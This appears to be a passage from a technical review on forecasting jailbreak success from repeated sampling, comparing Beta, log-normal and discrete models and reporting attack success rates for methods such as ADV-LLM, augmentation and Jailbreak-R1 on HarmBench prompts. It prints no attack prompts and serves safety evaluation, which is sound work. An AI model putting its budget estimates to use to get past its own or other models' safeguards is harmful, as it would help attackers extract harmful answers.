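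### The exception of Llama 3 8B

Schaeffer and colleagues give no exponent for Llama 3 8B because its attack success rate rose faster than a power law allows. They explain that every prompt jailbroke the model within the allowed number of attempts, so there was no heavy lower tail to slow the rise. If the 159 prompts had come from a Beta distribution with α = 0.35 and β = 3.15, about nine would still not have jailbroken the model after 10,000 attempts each. A thin lower tail could also produce the observed result. With α = 1 and β = 9, the expected number of such prompts is only 0.14.

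The claim that every prompt failed conflicts with the 94% in *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, probably because of manual review. The testers stopped working on a request once an automatic judge flagged an answer as harmful, and people later checked the flagged answers and rejected some. A request whose flagged answer was rejected counted as unbroken, even though it had attempts left. For Llama 3 8B, the missing 6% is nine or ten requests.

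The testers warn that the resulting plateau, which also appears for Claude 3 Opus, wrongly suggests a limit. Judging by the labels before review, Llama 3 8B had no prompts with a failure probability near zero, but the labels after review make it look as if 6% of the prompts could never fail.

### Beta fits and an alternative explanation

Levi fitted Beta distributions to the pass@k curves of Brown and colleagues. The fits gave a tail exponent α of about 0.35 and a β between 2 and 20, which together put the average chance of solving a problem on one attempt between about 2% and 15%. Levi's formula includes a ceiling, so the exponent describes only the problems that the model can eventually solve. Without the ceiling, the permanently unsolved problems would count as part of a slowly falling tail, which would tend to lower the fitted α.

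Levi also fitted the curves with a model in which every problem has the same p but successive attempts are increasingly correlated. Later attempts then add less and less, so pass@k again rises slowly. This model matched the data well at large k, so a pass@k curve alone does not prove that p varies among problems.

The exponential curves that Schaeffer and colleagues plotted for individual prompts do not show that the attempts were independent. They calculated each curve with the unbiased formula of Chen and colleagues, which uses only the numbers of successes and attempts. For k well below n, that formula gives a nearly exponential curve even if the successes came in clusters. Brown and colleagues provide better evidence because they generated every attempt separately with the same prompt and settings, so large differences in their success counts must reflect differences in p.

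### How training moves the lower tail

The tail exponent can change as a model learns. *Learning Shrinks the Hard Tail* (Levi, 2026) studies a linear model simple enough to analyse mathematically. The model predicts a number for each input, and the true answers scatter around a mean, more widely for some inputs than for others. An attempt succeeds if a randomly drawn answer is close enough to the prediction.

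Success can be unlikely because the answers scatter widely or because the prediction is wrong. Each cause adds its own power law to the surviving share, and the one with the smaller exponent dominates at large budgets. More training data reduces the prediction error and raises the corresponding exponent but does not change the scatter, so the overall exponent rises with training and then levels off.

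Levi found this pattern in simulations and in two small experiments. One used images whose labels people disagreed about, and in the other a small language model was trained on between 10 and 6,309 of a larger model's solutions to GSM8K problems. Levi conjectures that large language models follow the same pattern as they grow. The Pythia exponents rise with size, though part of that rise comes from fitting different stretches of the curve. The main analysis assumes a limiting exponent above 2, far from the 0.2–0.5 in the table, but Levi argues that the results about exponents still hold below 2.

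Reinforcement learning, which makes a model's successful attempts more likely, can instead lower the exponent. Decugis, O'Brien and colleagues (*Don't Let Gains FADE*, 2026) trained a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model on software tasks and measured the exponent on SWE-bench Verified, another set of real bugs. A common method called Dr. GRPO lowered it from 0.39 to 0.34. Two methods that put more weight on hard problems left it at 0.37 and 0.39.

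Under Dr. GRPO, a problem's influence on training is proportional to p(1 − p), which is largest at p = 0.5 and vanishes at zero. A problem that the model never solves provides no successes to learn from. Decugis and colleagues describe the effect through the log-odds of success, ℓ = log(p/(1 − p)):

ℓ after training = Λ + ν·ℓ before training + random noise.

The shift Λ helps all problems equally. The stretch ν is above 1 when easy problems gain more than hard ones. Near zero, ℓ is almost equal to log p, so without the noise the equation turns p into e^Λ·p^ν. The share of problems below a given p then shrinks like p^(α/ν) instead of p^α. For Dr. GRPO, the estimated ν is 1.23, which predicts that the tail exponent falls from 0.39 to about 0.32, close to the measured 0.34.

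A stretch can make the hardest problems harder while the average improves. Suppose ν is 1.23 and training raises one problem's p from 44% to 77%. The equation then gives Λ ≈ 1.5, and any problem that started below about 0.14% ends up with a lower p. One that started at 0.01% falls to about 0.005%. Tests with one attempt per problem would show a clear gain, and the loss would appear only after thousands of attempts per problem.

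### From capability data to safety data

The same equations apply when p is the chance of a harmful answer, but developers then want p to fall. If safety training divides every prompt's odds of failure by ten, the tail exponent α stays the same, and an attacker needs about ten times as many attempts to reach the same success rate. With α at 0.35, the share of prompts that have produced no harmful answer after a given large number of attempts is about 2.2 times as high as before.

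If the training instead works mainly on prompts that fail often, it pulls the log-odds closer together and ν is below 1. With ν = 0.8, an exponent of 0.35 rises to 0.44. The success rate at one attempt could drop sharply while prompts with failure probabilities near zero barely changed, so the benefit would shrink as the number of attempts grew. The flattening that Decugis and colleagues try to prevent in capability training would be welcome here, because it means attack success grows more slowly.

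*Best-of-N Jailbreaking* compares Llama 3 8B with and without an added defence called circuit breaking, though it does not follow the exponent through training as Decugis and colleagues do. After 10,000 attempts, the attack success rate was 52% with the defence and 94% without it. A difference at one budget can't show whether the defence changed the exponent or only shifted the curve towards more attempts. The defence does seem to have changed which requests were hard, since the rank correlation with other models was only 0.3–0.5, and dividing all the odds of success by the same number would have kept the requests in the same order.

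The two kinds of data also differ in their labels, and even checked answers contain errors. Brown and colleagues found unreliable tests for 34 of the 300 software bugs. The tests for 35 of 122 programming problems rejected solutions known to be correct. The only GSM8K problem that Llama 3 70B failed to solve in 10,000 attempts had a wrong answer in its key, so that error accounts for the model's entire surviving share.

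Safety labels are probably noisier than labels in mathematics and code, although these studies do not measure both kinds of error on a common scale. A judge has to decide how much harmful detail makes an answer harmful, and Larsen's results changed with the choice of judge. The jailbreak testers counted an answer as harmful if it gave relevant information, even if the answer was incomplete. They also reviewed only the answers the automatic judge had flagged, so harmful answers that it missed stayed labelled as safe.

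These errors affect the lower tail differently. If the judge misses half of all harmful answers on every prompt, each measured p is halved, so the curve keeps its exponent but takes twice as many attempts to reach the same value. If the judge wrongly flags safe answers at a constant rate, the false alarms set a minimum measured p, and the surviving share falls exponentially when the number of attempts is large.

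## Fitting a Beta distribution and forecasting from it

Most of the exponents above were estimated from up to 10,000 attempts per prompt. Testers with only 100 attempts per prompt must estimate the distribution of failure probabilities from far less data before forecasting ASR@N for larger N. All the methods in use start from a count of c failures in n attempts on each prompt, and they differ mainly in how they treat prompts with no failures.

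### Each prompt's observed rate

The simplest method averages 1 − (1 − c/n)^N over the prompts. Feng and colleagues call this the naive estimate. A prompt with no failures in testing has an observed rate of zero, so this method treats it as never failing and underestimates ASR@N.

When N is much larger than n, the naive estimate hardly extrapolates. With n = 100, a prompt that fails once has an estimated failure rate of 0.01, which implies a 99.996% chance of at least one failure in 1,000 attempts. The naive estimate therefore treats every prompt that failed in testing as almost certain to fail and all others as safe, so its forecast of ASR@1000 is nearly equal to ASR@100. For the Beta distribution with α = 0.35 and β = 3.15, the forecast averages 71.5%, while the true ASR@1000 is 87.2%.

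### A straight line through the curve

A second method extrapolates from the measured ASR@k curve instead of from the individual prompts. Testers compute ASR@k for every k up to n with the unbiased formula, plot the results on logarithmic axes, fit a straight line by least squares and extend it to N. Kazdan and colleagues raise several objections to this method.

The points on the curve all come from the same attempts, so they are not independent measurements. For a single prompt with at least one success and one failure, the estimate at any k determines the estimate at every other k. The points also differ greatly in accuracy, but ordinary least squares gives them equal weight. For one prompt, the variance of the estimate is p(1 − p)/n at k = 1 and (1 − p)^n − (1 − p)^(2n) at k = n. With p = 0.01 and n = 100, the standard deviation is 1 percentage point at k = 1 and 48 points at k = 100.

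The curve may also not have reached its final slope within the tested range. Suppose the unsolved share after k attempts is 0.9/k^0.5 + 0.1/k^0.1. The first term is larger at small k, but the second shrinks more slowly and dominates at large k. A straight line on log-log axes through the values at 1 and 10 attempts predicts that 1.8% of the problems will remain unsolved after 10,000, but the true share is 4.9%.

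Kazdan and colleagues add that these lines often predict success rates above 100%. This happens because they fitted log(pass@k) as a straight line in log k, which has no ceiling. In the Beta example, ASR is 10% at one attempt and 41% at ten, and such a line through those two points reaches 168% at 100 attempts. The original power law, −log(ASR@N) = a·N^(−b), never exceeds 100%. Fitted to the same two points, it predicts 87.5% at 1,000 attempts, close to the true 87.2%. Real measurements are noisier than this example, but the predictions above 100% are not evidence against the original power law.

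### Sorting prompts into bins

Schaeffer and colleagues fitted the distribution of p directly. They divided the range of p into bins, counted the prompts whose observed failure rate fell into each bin, and chose the distribution whose probabilities best matched the counts. They used bins because testers who make n attempts per prompt cannot measure a failure probability between 0 and 1/n, but can count the prompts with no failures. Those prompts go in the lowest bin, so the fit does not have to set their p to zero.

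On synthetic data with a known exponent, the method's relative error was about a tenth of that of the straight-line fit, which needed 100 to 10,000 times as many attempts to reach the same accuracy. The fitted distribution was used to find the exponent, not to forecast success rates beyond the measured budgets.

Kazdan and colleagues extended the binned fit to such forecasts and found that it put too much weight near zero. In one simulation, they drew 10,000 success probabilities uniformly between 0 and 1 and made 100 attempts at each problem. The fitted density rose towards zero when it should have been flat. They blame the choice of bins. The excess weight near zero makes forecasts of pass@k too low, and the binned fit did underestimate pass@k at large k in their tests on real data.

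The method also treats an observed rate as equally reliable whether it comes from 10 attempts or 1,000, so it doesn't suit tests with unequal numbers of attempts.

### The Beta-binomial likelihood

Bins are unnecessary if the model describes the counts themselves. For a prompt with a known p, the chance of exactly c failures in n attempts is C(n, c)·p^c·(1 − p)^(n−c). Averaging this over a Beta distribution of p gives the Beta-binomial probability

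P(c) = C(n, c) · B(α + c, β + n − c) / B(α, β).

The likelihood of a pair (α, β) is the product of these probabilities over all the prompts. A computer searches for the pair with the largest likelihood, usually by maximising its logarithm. C(n, c) does not depend on α or β, so the search can leave it out and maximise the sum over prompts of

log B(α + c, β + n − c) − log B(α, β).

The fit estimates the Beta distribution's two parameters, which can be put into the exact Beta formula to calculate S(N) at any budget. For a prompt with no failures, P(0) equals S(n), the chance that a prompt drawn from the distribution has no failures in the whole test. The fit therefore allows for every value of p that could have produced zero failures.

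The next table shows the expected results of 100 attempts on each of 159 prompts under two Beta distributions with a mean of 0.1.

| Failures in 100 attempts | Prompts, α = 0.35, β = 3.15 | Prompts, α = 1, β = 9 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 45 | 13 |
| 1 | 16 | 12 |
| 2 | 10 | 11 |
| 3 or more | 88 | 122 |

The first two rows contain much of the information about α. Under the model, the expected number of prompts with one failure divided by the expected number with none is αn/(n − 1 + β), which is close to α when n is much larger than β. In the table, this ratio is 0.34 for α = 0.35 and 0.93 for α = 1.

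The number of attempts can differ between prompts, since each count enters the likelihood with its own n. Testers can also use earlier results to decide when to stop, as in *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, or which prompt to try next. Such a rule multiplies the likelihood by a factor that contains neither α nor β, so it does not by itself bias the likelihood or change the best fit.

The fitted distribution also gives forecasts for single prompts. *When Does Longer Reasoning Help?* (2026) fits a Beta distribution to counts from 57 problems with this likelihood, separately for each language model, and then updates it with each problem's own count. The chance of no success in N further attempts is the product of

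(β + n − c + j)/(α + β + n + j), for j = 0, 1, …, N − 1.

With α = 0.35 and β = 3.15, a prompt with no failures in 100 attempts has a 56% chance of at least one failure in the next 1,000, while the naive estimate is zero. With one failure in 100 attempts, the chance is 96%.

### Tests on mathematics, code and jailbreak data

Kazdan and colleagues compared the methods on existing data from MATH, CodeContests and a set of jailbreak prompts, with three to six models for each. They used about 10,000 attempts on each of 100 to 200 problems as the ground truth. The jailbreak data are less reliable because of the early stopping. In the main comparison, each method received 10,000 attempts in total, or 50 to 100 per problem, and forecast pass@k for k up to 1,000.

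The Beta-binomial forecasts were the closest to the ground truth across models and data sets. For some models, their mean squared error was less than a tenth of the other methods' errors, so their typical error was less than a third as large. The straight line gave the worst forecasts, even though Kazdan and colleagues capped them at 100% before computing the errors.

The comparison was not quite even, because the Beta-binomial method also used adaptive sampling, which gives harder problems more attempts, while the other methods spread their attempts uniformly. Kazdan and colleagues could not easily isolate the effect of the sampling on their real data. A simulation with uniform sampling for both methods suggests that the likelihood itself matters a great deal. With 64 problems, four attempts at each and k = 1,000, the root-mean-square error was 0.4 percentage points for the Beta-binomial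 fit and 17 points for the binned fit. But the simulation drew its success probabilities from a uniform distribution, which is a Beta distribution with α = β = 1, so the Beta-binomial model was correct by construction.

Kazdan and colleagues also worked out the likelihood for a Beta distribution with a third parameter, the largest possible p, which Schaeffer and colleagues had used. Adding this parameter did not improve the forecasts.

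Kazdan and colleagues had data from 10,000 attempts per problem, so they could not measure success probabilities below 0.0001. They describe this as a hard limit on their tests and note that AI developers need forecasts for budgets several orders of magnitude larger. Developers can make far more attempts than academic researchers, so Kazdan and colleagues suggest that fitting a power law might work better for developers than it did in these tests.

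### What more attempts cannot correct

Kazdan and colleagues also consider the case where the number of attempts grows without limit while the set of problems stays fixed. Each observed rate then approaches the problem's true p, and the fitted α and β approach the values that maximise the Beta likelihood of those true probabilities. The forecast therefore converges to the pass@k of the best-fitting Beta distribution, which can differ from the true pass@k.

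The limiting fit maximises the average over problems of

(α − 1)·log p + (β − 1)·log(1 − p) − log B(α, β).

This expression depends on the data only through the average of log p and the average of log(1 − p). Two sets of prompts with the same averages therefore get the same fitted distribution and forecast, even if their lower tails have different shapes.

Suppose half the prompts have p = 0.3 and half have p = 0.001. The best-fitting Beta distribution has α ≈ 0.30 and β ≈ 2.0.

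| Budget (N) | True ASR@N | Forecast of the best-fitting Beta |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 55% | 71% |
| 1,000 | 82% | 86% |
| 10,000 | practically 100% | 93% |

The forecast is too high at 100 attempts because the Beta distribution assigns some prompts failure probabilities between 0.001 and 0.3, where there are none. It is too low at 10,000 attempts because the distribution also assigns some prompts probabilities far below 0.001. No number of extra attempts would remove these errors as long as the testers kept fitting a Beta distribution.

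### The two SABER formulas

Feng and colleagues use the same likelihood in a method that they call SABER, built for jailbreak tests. In place of the exact Beta formula, they mostly use its large-N approximation. The plug-in version inserts the fitted parameters:

ASR@N ≈ 1 − [Γ(α + β)/Γ(β)]·N^(−α).

Their preferred version also uses the attack success rate measured at the end of the test. According to the approximation, the surviving share is A·n^(−α) after n attempts and A·N^(−α) after N, with the same constant A. Dividing one by the other removes A, and with it β:

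ASR@N ≈ 1 − (1 − ASR@n)·(n/N)^α.

Feng and colleagues call this the anchored estimate. It starts from the measured ASR@n and uses only α from the fit to extrapolate, so a Beta distribution that fits poorly at n attempts distorts the forecast less. But any error in ASR@n carries over into the forecast. When they gave prompts unequal numbers of attempts, averaging 50, the plug-in version's forecast of ASR@200 was better than the anchored one by 0.8 percentage points.

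For an example of an anchored forecast, take one of their attacks on GPT-4.1-mini. Its ASR@100 was about 77.2%, and the fitted α was 0.37. To forecast ASR@1000:

1. The surviving share at 100 attempts is 1 − 0.772 = 0.228.
2. The budget grows tenfold, so the surviving share shrinks by a factor of (100/1,000)^0.37 = 0.427.
3. The forecast surviving share is 0.228 × 0.427 = 0.097, so ASR@1000 is about 90.3%.

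Feng and colleagues repeated the forecast five times, with a new fit each time. The forecasts averaged 89.4%, and the measured value was 92.6%. The surviving share therefore fell between 100 and 1,000 attempts with an exponent of about 0.49 instead of 0.37, which suggests that there are fewer prompts with very small p than under the fitted Beta distribution.

Both formulas assume that n and N are large compared with β. Adding β + (α − 1)/2 to each budget corrects most of the error at small budgets. Feng and colleagues consider the correction negligible at large N. Even for the combination with the largest fitted β (16.2), omitting it raises the forecast by only about 0.7 points when extrapolating from 100 to 1,000 attempts.

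### From 100 attempts to 1,000

Feng and colleagues tested SABER on the 159 HarmBench prompts with 12 combinations of three attack methods, two models and two judges (HarmBench's own classifier and GPT-4.1-mini). In each combination, they made 10,000 attempts on every prompt to establish the true ASR@1000. They then forecast it from only 100 of those attempts per prompt, drawn at random, and repeated this five times.

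| Attack | Model | Judge | Fitted α | Naive forecast | Anchored forecast | Measured ASR@1000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADV-LLM | GPT-4.1-mini | HarmBench | 0.16 | 63.4% | 74.3% | 75.2% |
| ADV-LLM | GPT-4.1-mini | GPT | 0.15 | 58.9% | 70.0% | 72.2% |
| ADV-LLM | Llama 3.1 8B | HarmBench | 1.44 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| ADV-LLM | Llama 3.1 8B | GPT | 1.01 | 98.0% | 99.8% | 99.3% |
| Augmentation | GPT-4.1-mini | HarmBench | 0.37 | 77.2% | 89.4% | 92.6% |
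| Augmentation | GPT-4.1-mini | GPT | 0.31 | 67.0% | 82.5% | 88.6% |
| Augmentation | Llama 3.1 8B | HarmBench | 0.81 | 81.1% | 96.4% | 97.6% |
| Augmentation | Llama 3.1 8B | GPT | 0.54 | 65.4% | 88.9% | 88.0% |
| Jailbreak-R1 | GPT-4.1-mini | HarmBench | 0.99 | 97.5% | 99.7% | 100.0% |
| Jailbreak-R1 | GPT-4.1-mini | GPT | 0.72 | 90.3% | 97.9% | 98.4% |
| Jailbreak-R1 | Llama 3.1 8B | HarmBench | 0.64 | 86.5% | 96.4% | 98.7% |
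| Jailbreak-R1 | Llama 3.1 8B | GPT | 0.51 | 73.3% | 90.6% | 92.7% |

The anchored forecasts missed by 1.66 percentage points on average and the naive forecasts by 12.04. (The paper's introduction gives 1.25 for the anchored forecasts, but the errors for the 12 combinations average 1.66.)

The test is easier than these figures suggest, partly because the extrapolation is only tenfold. The naive forecasts are practically equal to ASR@100, so they show how much room for growth was left. In 8 of the 12 combinations, ASR@100 was already above 70%, so any forecast between ASR@100 and 100% would have missed by less than 30 points.

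Much of the improvement also comes from letting the surviving share fall after the test ends. Using α = 0.5 for every combination, with no fitting, would give a mean error of about 3.4 points, mostly from ADV-LLM against GPT-4.1-mini, where the fitted exponents are close to 0.15. On the other ten combinations, the fixed exponent would do slightly better than the fitted ones, with a mean error of 1.2 points against 1.7. No one could have known in advance that 0.5 would suit those ten, so fitting is still worthwhile, mainly as protection against cases like the other two.

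The anchored forecast was too low in nine combinations and too high in two. Feng and colleagues also noticed this tendency to underestimate and list it as a problem for future work. Underestimating is the more dangerous error in a safety test because it makes the model look safer than it is.

Feng and colleagues checked whether the counts were compatible with a Beta distribution. Nine combinations passed, one was marginal and two failed. The three that did not pass tended to have too many prompts with observed rates near 0 or 1. The mean forecast error for these three was 2.9 points, compared with 1.2 for the nine that passed. The marginal case had the largest error of the twelve, 6.05 points. A poor fit at 100 attempts is therefore a reason to trust the forecast less, although two of the three errors were small.

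For forecasts of ASR@1000, raising the number of attempts per prompt, n, from 50 to 200 reduced the anchored error from 2.3 to 1.3 points, partly because the forecast then extrapolated less far. Using fewer prompts increased the error, from 1.7 points with all 159 prompts to 2.1 with 80 and 2.9 with 40.

In a simulation with α = 0.4, β = 4 and a fixed total of 10,000 attempts, the estimate of α varied least with about ten attempts on each of 1,000 prompts. This favours using more prompts over making more attempts per prompt when the failure probabilities follow a Beta distribution, as they did in the simulation. A tester who doubts the Beta model has more reason to make many attempts per prompt, because ten attempts give almost no direct information about prompts with p near 0.001.

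Feng and colleagues also derive a confidence interval by putting the upper and lower limits for α into the anchored formula. In the worked example, a range of 0.30 to 0.44 for α would give forecasts from 88.6% to 91.7%, all below the measured 92.6%. This kind of interval doesn't account for uncertainty in ASR@n or the possibility that the distribution is not a Beta.

### How the weaker attack overtakes the stronger one

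The fitted parameters in the table account for augmentation having overtaken ADV-LLM against GPT-4.1-mini by N = 15, despite its lower ASR@1. With the HarmBench judge, the fit gives α = 0.16 and β = 0.44 for ADV-LLM, and α = 0.37 and β = 2.14 for augmentation. The means, α/(α + β), put ASR@1 at about 27% for ADV-LLM and 15% for augmentation.

Both Beta parameters for ADV-LLM are below 1, so its density rises toward 0 and 1. ADV-LLM succeeds almost every time on many prompts and almost never on many others, so most of its successes come in the first few attempts. Augmentation has fewer prompts at either extreme, and repeated attempts help it more. The two fitted curves cross at about nine attempts, reasonably close to the measured crossing. After 1,000 attempts, augmentation had succeeded on 92.6% of the prompts and ADV-LLM on 75.2%.

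### How many attempts reach 95%

The anchored formula can also run in reverse. To find the budget at which the attack success rate reaches a target τ, set ASR@N equal to τ and solve for N:

N = n·[(1 − ASR@n)/(1 − τ)]^(1/α).

Feng and colleagues report three forecasts of the budget needed for 95%, each from 200 attempts per prompt.

| Attack | Model | Judge | Forecast | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
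| Augmentation | Llama 3.1 8B | HarmBench | 466 | 484 |
| Jailbreak-R1 | Llama 3.1 8B | HarmBench | 382 | 320 |
| Jailbreak-R1 | GPT-4.1-mini | GPT | 197 | 223 |

The errors range from 4% to 19%, but no measured budget is more than two and a half times the test budget. The third forecast is for fewer than the 200 attempts already made, so it involved no extrapolation.

Feng and colleagues' formula implies that risk grows more slowly with N when α is small than when α is large, although they write the opposite. For example, reducing the share of prompts that survive the test from 20% to 5% requires increasing the budget by a factor of 4^(1/α), which is 5.7 for α = 0.8 and 1,024 for α = 0.2.

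Because of the exponent 1/α, these forecasts are also very sensitive to α when α is small. For ADV-LLM against GPT-4.1-mini, with an ASR@100 of 63.4% and α = 0.16, the formula predicts that reaching an ASR of 95% would take about 25 million attempts per prompt. With α = 0.20, it would take about 2 million. The same change in α raises the forecast of ASR@1000 only from 74.7% to 76.9%.

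## Beta, log-normal and discrete mixtures compared

SABER extrapolates with a single exponent, α, because the lower tail of a Beta distribution is a power of p. Other distributions can fit the results of a small test about as well but have a very different lower tail, so their forecasts diverge as the budget grows.

### The local exponent

The slope of the surviving share on a log-log plot is a convenient way to compare distributions. The size of this slope at a budget of N is the local exponent. Differentiating S(N), which is close to the average of e^(−pN), gives

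local exponent = N × (average of p·e^(−pN)) / (average of e^(−pN)).

The ratio of the two averages is the mean failure probability among prompts that have survived N attempts. The local exponent is therefore the average number of failures a surviving prompt would produce in another N attempts.

With a Beta distribution, the mean failure probability among survivors is α/(α + β + N), so the local exponent approaches α as N grows. When N is large, increasing it tenfold makes the mean about ten times lower, so their product, and therefore the exponent, barely changes. The Kumaraswamy distribution that Schaeffer and colleagues used behaves the same way.

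In a finite discrete mixture, p takes only a few values. If the smallest of them, p₁, is above zero, nearly all survivors eventually have p = p₁. The local exponent is then N·p₁, which grows in proportion to the budget. If some prompts have p exactly zero, they eventually make up nearly all the survivors, and the local exponent falls to zero.

A log-normal distribution, in which log p is normally distributed, lies between the power law and the exponential. Let m be the median of p and σ the standard deviation of log p. Prompts far below the median are more likely to survive N attempts, but they are also rarer. Most survivors have values of p near the point where these two effects balance:

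N·p ≈ log(m/p) / σ².

The left side is the expected number of failures in N attempts, so it is approximately the local exponent. The right side is how far the survivors lie below the median on a log scale, divided by σ². As N grows, the survivors move further below the median, and the local exponent rises roughly in proportion to log N. *Escaping Alignment* gives a more exact version, with a correction that never exceeds 0.125.

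The exponent keeps rising because the lower tail of a log-normal shrinks faster than any power of p. With m = 0.058 and σ = 1.05, 4.7% of prompts have p below 0.01, 0.005% have p below 0.001, and fewer than one in a billion have p below 0.0001. The first tenfold drop in the threshold reduces the share of prompts by a factor of about 870, and the second by a factor of about 83,000. Under a Beta distribution with α = 0.35, each tenfold drop reduces the share by a factor of only about 2.2.

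In a logit-normal distribution, the log-odds of p are normally distributed, rather than log p as in a log-normal. The log-odds equal log p − log(1 − p), and the second term is close to zero when p is small. At p = 0.01, the log-odds and log p differ by only about 0.01, so the two distributions have practically the same lower tail. They differ at large p, where the logit-normal keeps p below 1 but the log-normal needs a cap.

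| Distribution of p | Lower tail | Local exponent at large N | S(N) at large N |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beta, Kumaraswamy | Shrinks like p^α | α | Power law |
| Log-normal, logit-normal | Shrinks faster than any power of p | Rises with log N | Falls faster than any power law, slower than an exponential |
| Discrete, smallest value p₁ above zero | Empty below p₁ | N·p₁ | Exponential |
| Any distribution with a share w at zero | Never falls below w | Falls to 0 | Levels off at w |

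### Four distributions with the same mean and second moment

The Beta distribution with α = 0.35 and β = 3.15 has a mean of 0.1 and a second moment (the average of p²) of 0.03. These two numbers determine the expected results of tests with one or two attempts per prompt, because S(1) is 1 minus the mean and S(2) is 1 minus twice the mean plus the second moment. Any distribution with the same two values therefore leaves an expected 90% of prompts without a failure after one attempt and 83% after two.

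For a log-normal distribution, the second moment divided by the square of the mean equals e^(σ²). Here the ratio is 3, so σ² = log 3 ≈ 1.10, and the median is 0.1/√3 ≈ 0.058. About 0.3% of the distribution lies above 1. Capping those values at 1 lowers the mean to 0.0985 and the second moment to 0.025, which leaves S(1) and S(2) almost unchanged.

Two discrete mixtures also match. In one, 71% of prompts have p = 0.01 and 29% have p = 0.32. In the other, two thirds of prompts never fail and one third have p = 0.3.

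| Attempts (N) | Beta | Log-normal | p = 0.01 or 0.32 | p = 0 or 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| 2 | 83% | 83% | 83% | 83% |
| 10 | 59.0% | 51.2% | 65.0% | 67.6% |
| 100 | 28.5% | 6.2% | 26.1% | 66.7% |
| 1,000 | 12.8% | 0.047% | 0.003% | 66.7% |
| 10,000 | 5.7% | 0.00001% | practically 0% | 66.7% |

Of 159 prompts, about 20 would survive 1,000 attempts under the Beta distribution. Under the log-normal, the chance that even one would survive is only about 7%. Under a logit-normal with the same centre and spread on the log-odds scale, 6.4% of prompts survive 100 attempts and 0.047% survive 1,000, the same share as under the log-normal at 1,000.

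The local exponent explains the gap. For the Beta distribution, it is 0.27 at 10 attempts, 0.34 at 100 and 0.35 from then on. For the log-normal, it is about 0.5 at 10 attempts, 1.5 at 100, 2.9 at 1,000 and 4.5 at 10,000.

Ten attempts per prompt would already help to tell the Beta and log-normal distributions apart. The table shows the expected counts for 159 prompts.

| Failures in 10 attempts | Prompts, Beta | Prompts, log-normal |
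|---|---|---|
| 0 | 94 | 81 |
| 1 | 27 | 41 |
| 2 or more | 38 | 36 |

Even with the counts grouped this coarsely, the data would typically be at least 40 times as likely under the true distribution as under the other. This comparison is easy because both distributions are fixed in advance. If a tester fits the parameters instead, the two families can become much more similar within the tested range.

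Testers can estimate the local exponent without choosing a family, by counting the prompts that fail once in n attempts and those that never fail. The ratio of the expected first count to the expected second nearly equals the local exponent at N = n. Here the ratio is 0.29 for the Beta distribution and 0.50 for the log-normal. After 100 attempts, the ratios would be about 0.34 and 1.5. A ratio that keeps rising with n suggests a thinner tail than a power law, and one that falls towards zero suggests that some prompts can never fail.

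### A log-normal distribution from a barrier model

In *Escaping Alignment*, Marco Biroli derives an approximately log-normal distribution from a physics model in which a particle trapped in a valley escapes by crossing an energy barrier. The chance of crossing falls exponentially with the height of the barrier. The valley represents safe answers, and an escape represents a harmful answer.

Each attempt uses a random variation of a prompt. The chance that it yields a harmful answer is

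e^(−a − h/T),

where T is the temperature. The base barrier a is the same for every variation of a prompt. The extra barrier h changes from one variation to the next and follows an exponential distribution with rate b. Across prompts, a and log b are normally distributed and may be correlated. The model therefore has five parameters: two means, two standard deviations and a correlation.

A prompt's failure probability p is the average over its variations. Averaging e^(−h/T) over the exponential distribution gives bT/(1 + bT), so

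−log p = a + log(1 + 1/(bT)).

The first term is normal. The second is a smooth function of log b, which is also normal, and the sum is close to normal. This makes p close to log-normal, and ASR@N depends almost entirely on the mean and standard deviation of −log p.

Because T divides only the extra barrier, the model also predicts how failure rates change with temperature. Biroli fitted it at T = 1 and predicted the results for 100 prompts at four other temperatures between 0.5 and 1.5. The errors were 3.7 to 7.5 times smaller than those of a model that divides the whole barrier by T.

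Biroli fitted the barrier model to five open models with 3 to 9 billion parameters. The next table converts the fitted means and standard deviations into a median p and the factor by which p changes over one standard deviation.

| Model | Prompts | Median p | Factor for one standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B (before chat training) | 100 | 49% | 1.4 |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 400 | 4.6% | 1.7 |
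| Gemma-2-9B-it | 100 | 4.8% | 2.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 400 | 1.2% | 5.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 100 | 6.4% | 6.6 |

The medians do not rank the chat models by safety, because Biroli adjusted the strength of the variations for each model. The spread strongly affects the lower tail. At N = 100, the fit implies a local exponent of about 2.4 for Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and 0.5 for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, so an attacker would use up the 3B model's remaining prompts far more quickly.

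Biroli also estimated a and log b separately for each prompt with enough failures, and could not distinguish the estimates from normal distributions. Only a few of 400 prompts lie far out in the tail, so such a comparison mostly tests the middle of a distribution, and forecasts at large budgets are a harder test.

### Forecasts checked at 10,000 attempts

Biroli ran that test on the two Qwen chat models, using 400 harmful prompts from the public AdvBench collection. The first run used 100 variations of each prompt and 300 answers to each variation, or 12 million answers per model. An independent second run used 10,000 new variations of each prompt and one answer to each variation. Biroli fitted the barrier model to the first run and used it to predict the surviving share in the second. Biroli then compared the result with a Beta distribution fitted by the Beta-binomial likelihood and with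 a plain power law.

The error measure is the average difference between the base-10 logarithms of the predicted and measured surviving shares, for budgets above 100 and up to 10,000. An error of 0.3 means the prediction is wrong by a factor of two. With Granite Guardian, the main automatic judge, the barrier model's error was 0.09 (a factor of about 1.2) on both the 3B and 7B models. The Beta distribution's error was 0.22 (a factor of about 1.6) on the 3B model and 0.29 (a factor of about 1.9) on the 7B model.

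The 7B result matters more in practice because the two forecasts diverged within a few hundred attempts, while many prompts still survived. On the 3B model, they were equally accurate up to about 300 attempts and diverged only when the surviving share fell below 0.001, which is less than half a prompt in a set of 400.

The measured local exponent also rose with the budget, as a log-normal distribution predicts. On the 3B model, it went from 0.1 at N = 2 to above 2 at budgets between 100 and 1,000. Part of that rise comes from the small number of prompts. From about N = 111, the hardest prompt dominates the surviving share and makes the curve exponential. The 7B results are less affected by this, since no single prompt contributes more than half of the surviving share up to 5,000 attempts.

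| Attempts (N) | 7B model, Granite | 7B model, HarmBench judge | Barrier model fitted to HarmBench labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.33 | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| 100 | 0.49 | 0.24 | 0.23 |
| 300 | 0.63 | 0.37 | 0.34 |
| 1,000 | 0.74 | 0.53 | 0.48 |
| 3,000 | 0.89 | 0.65 | 0.63 |

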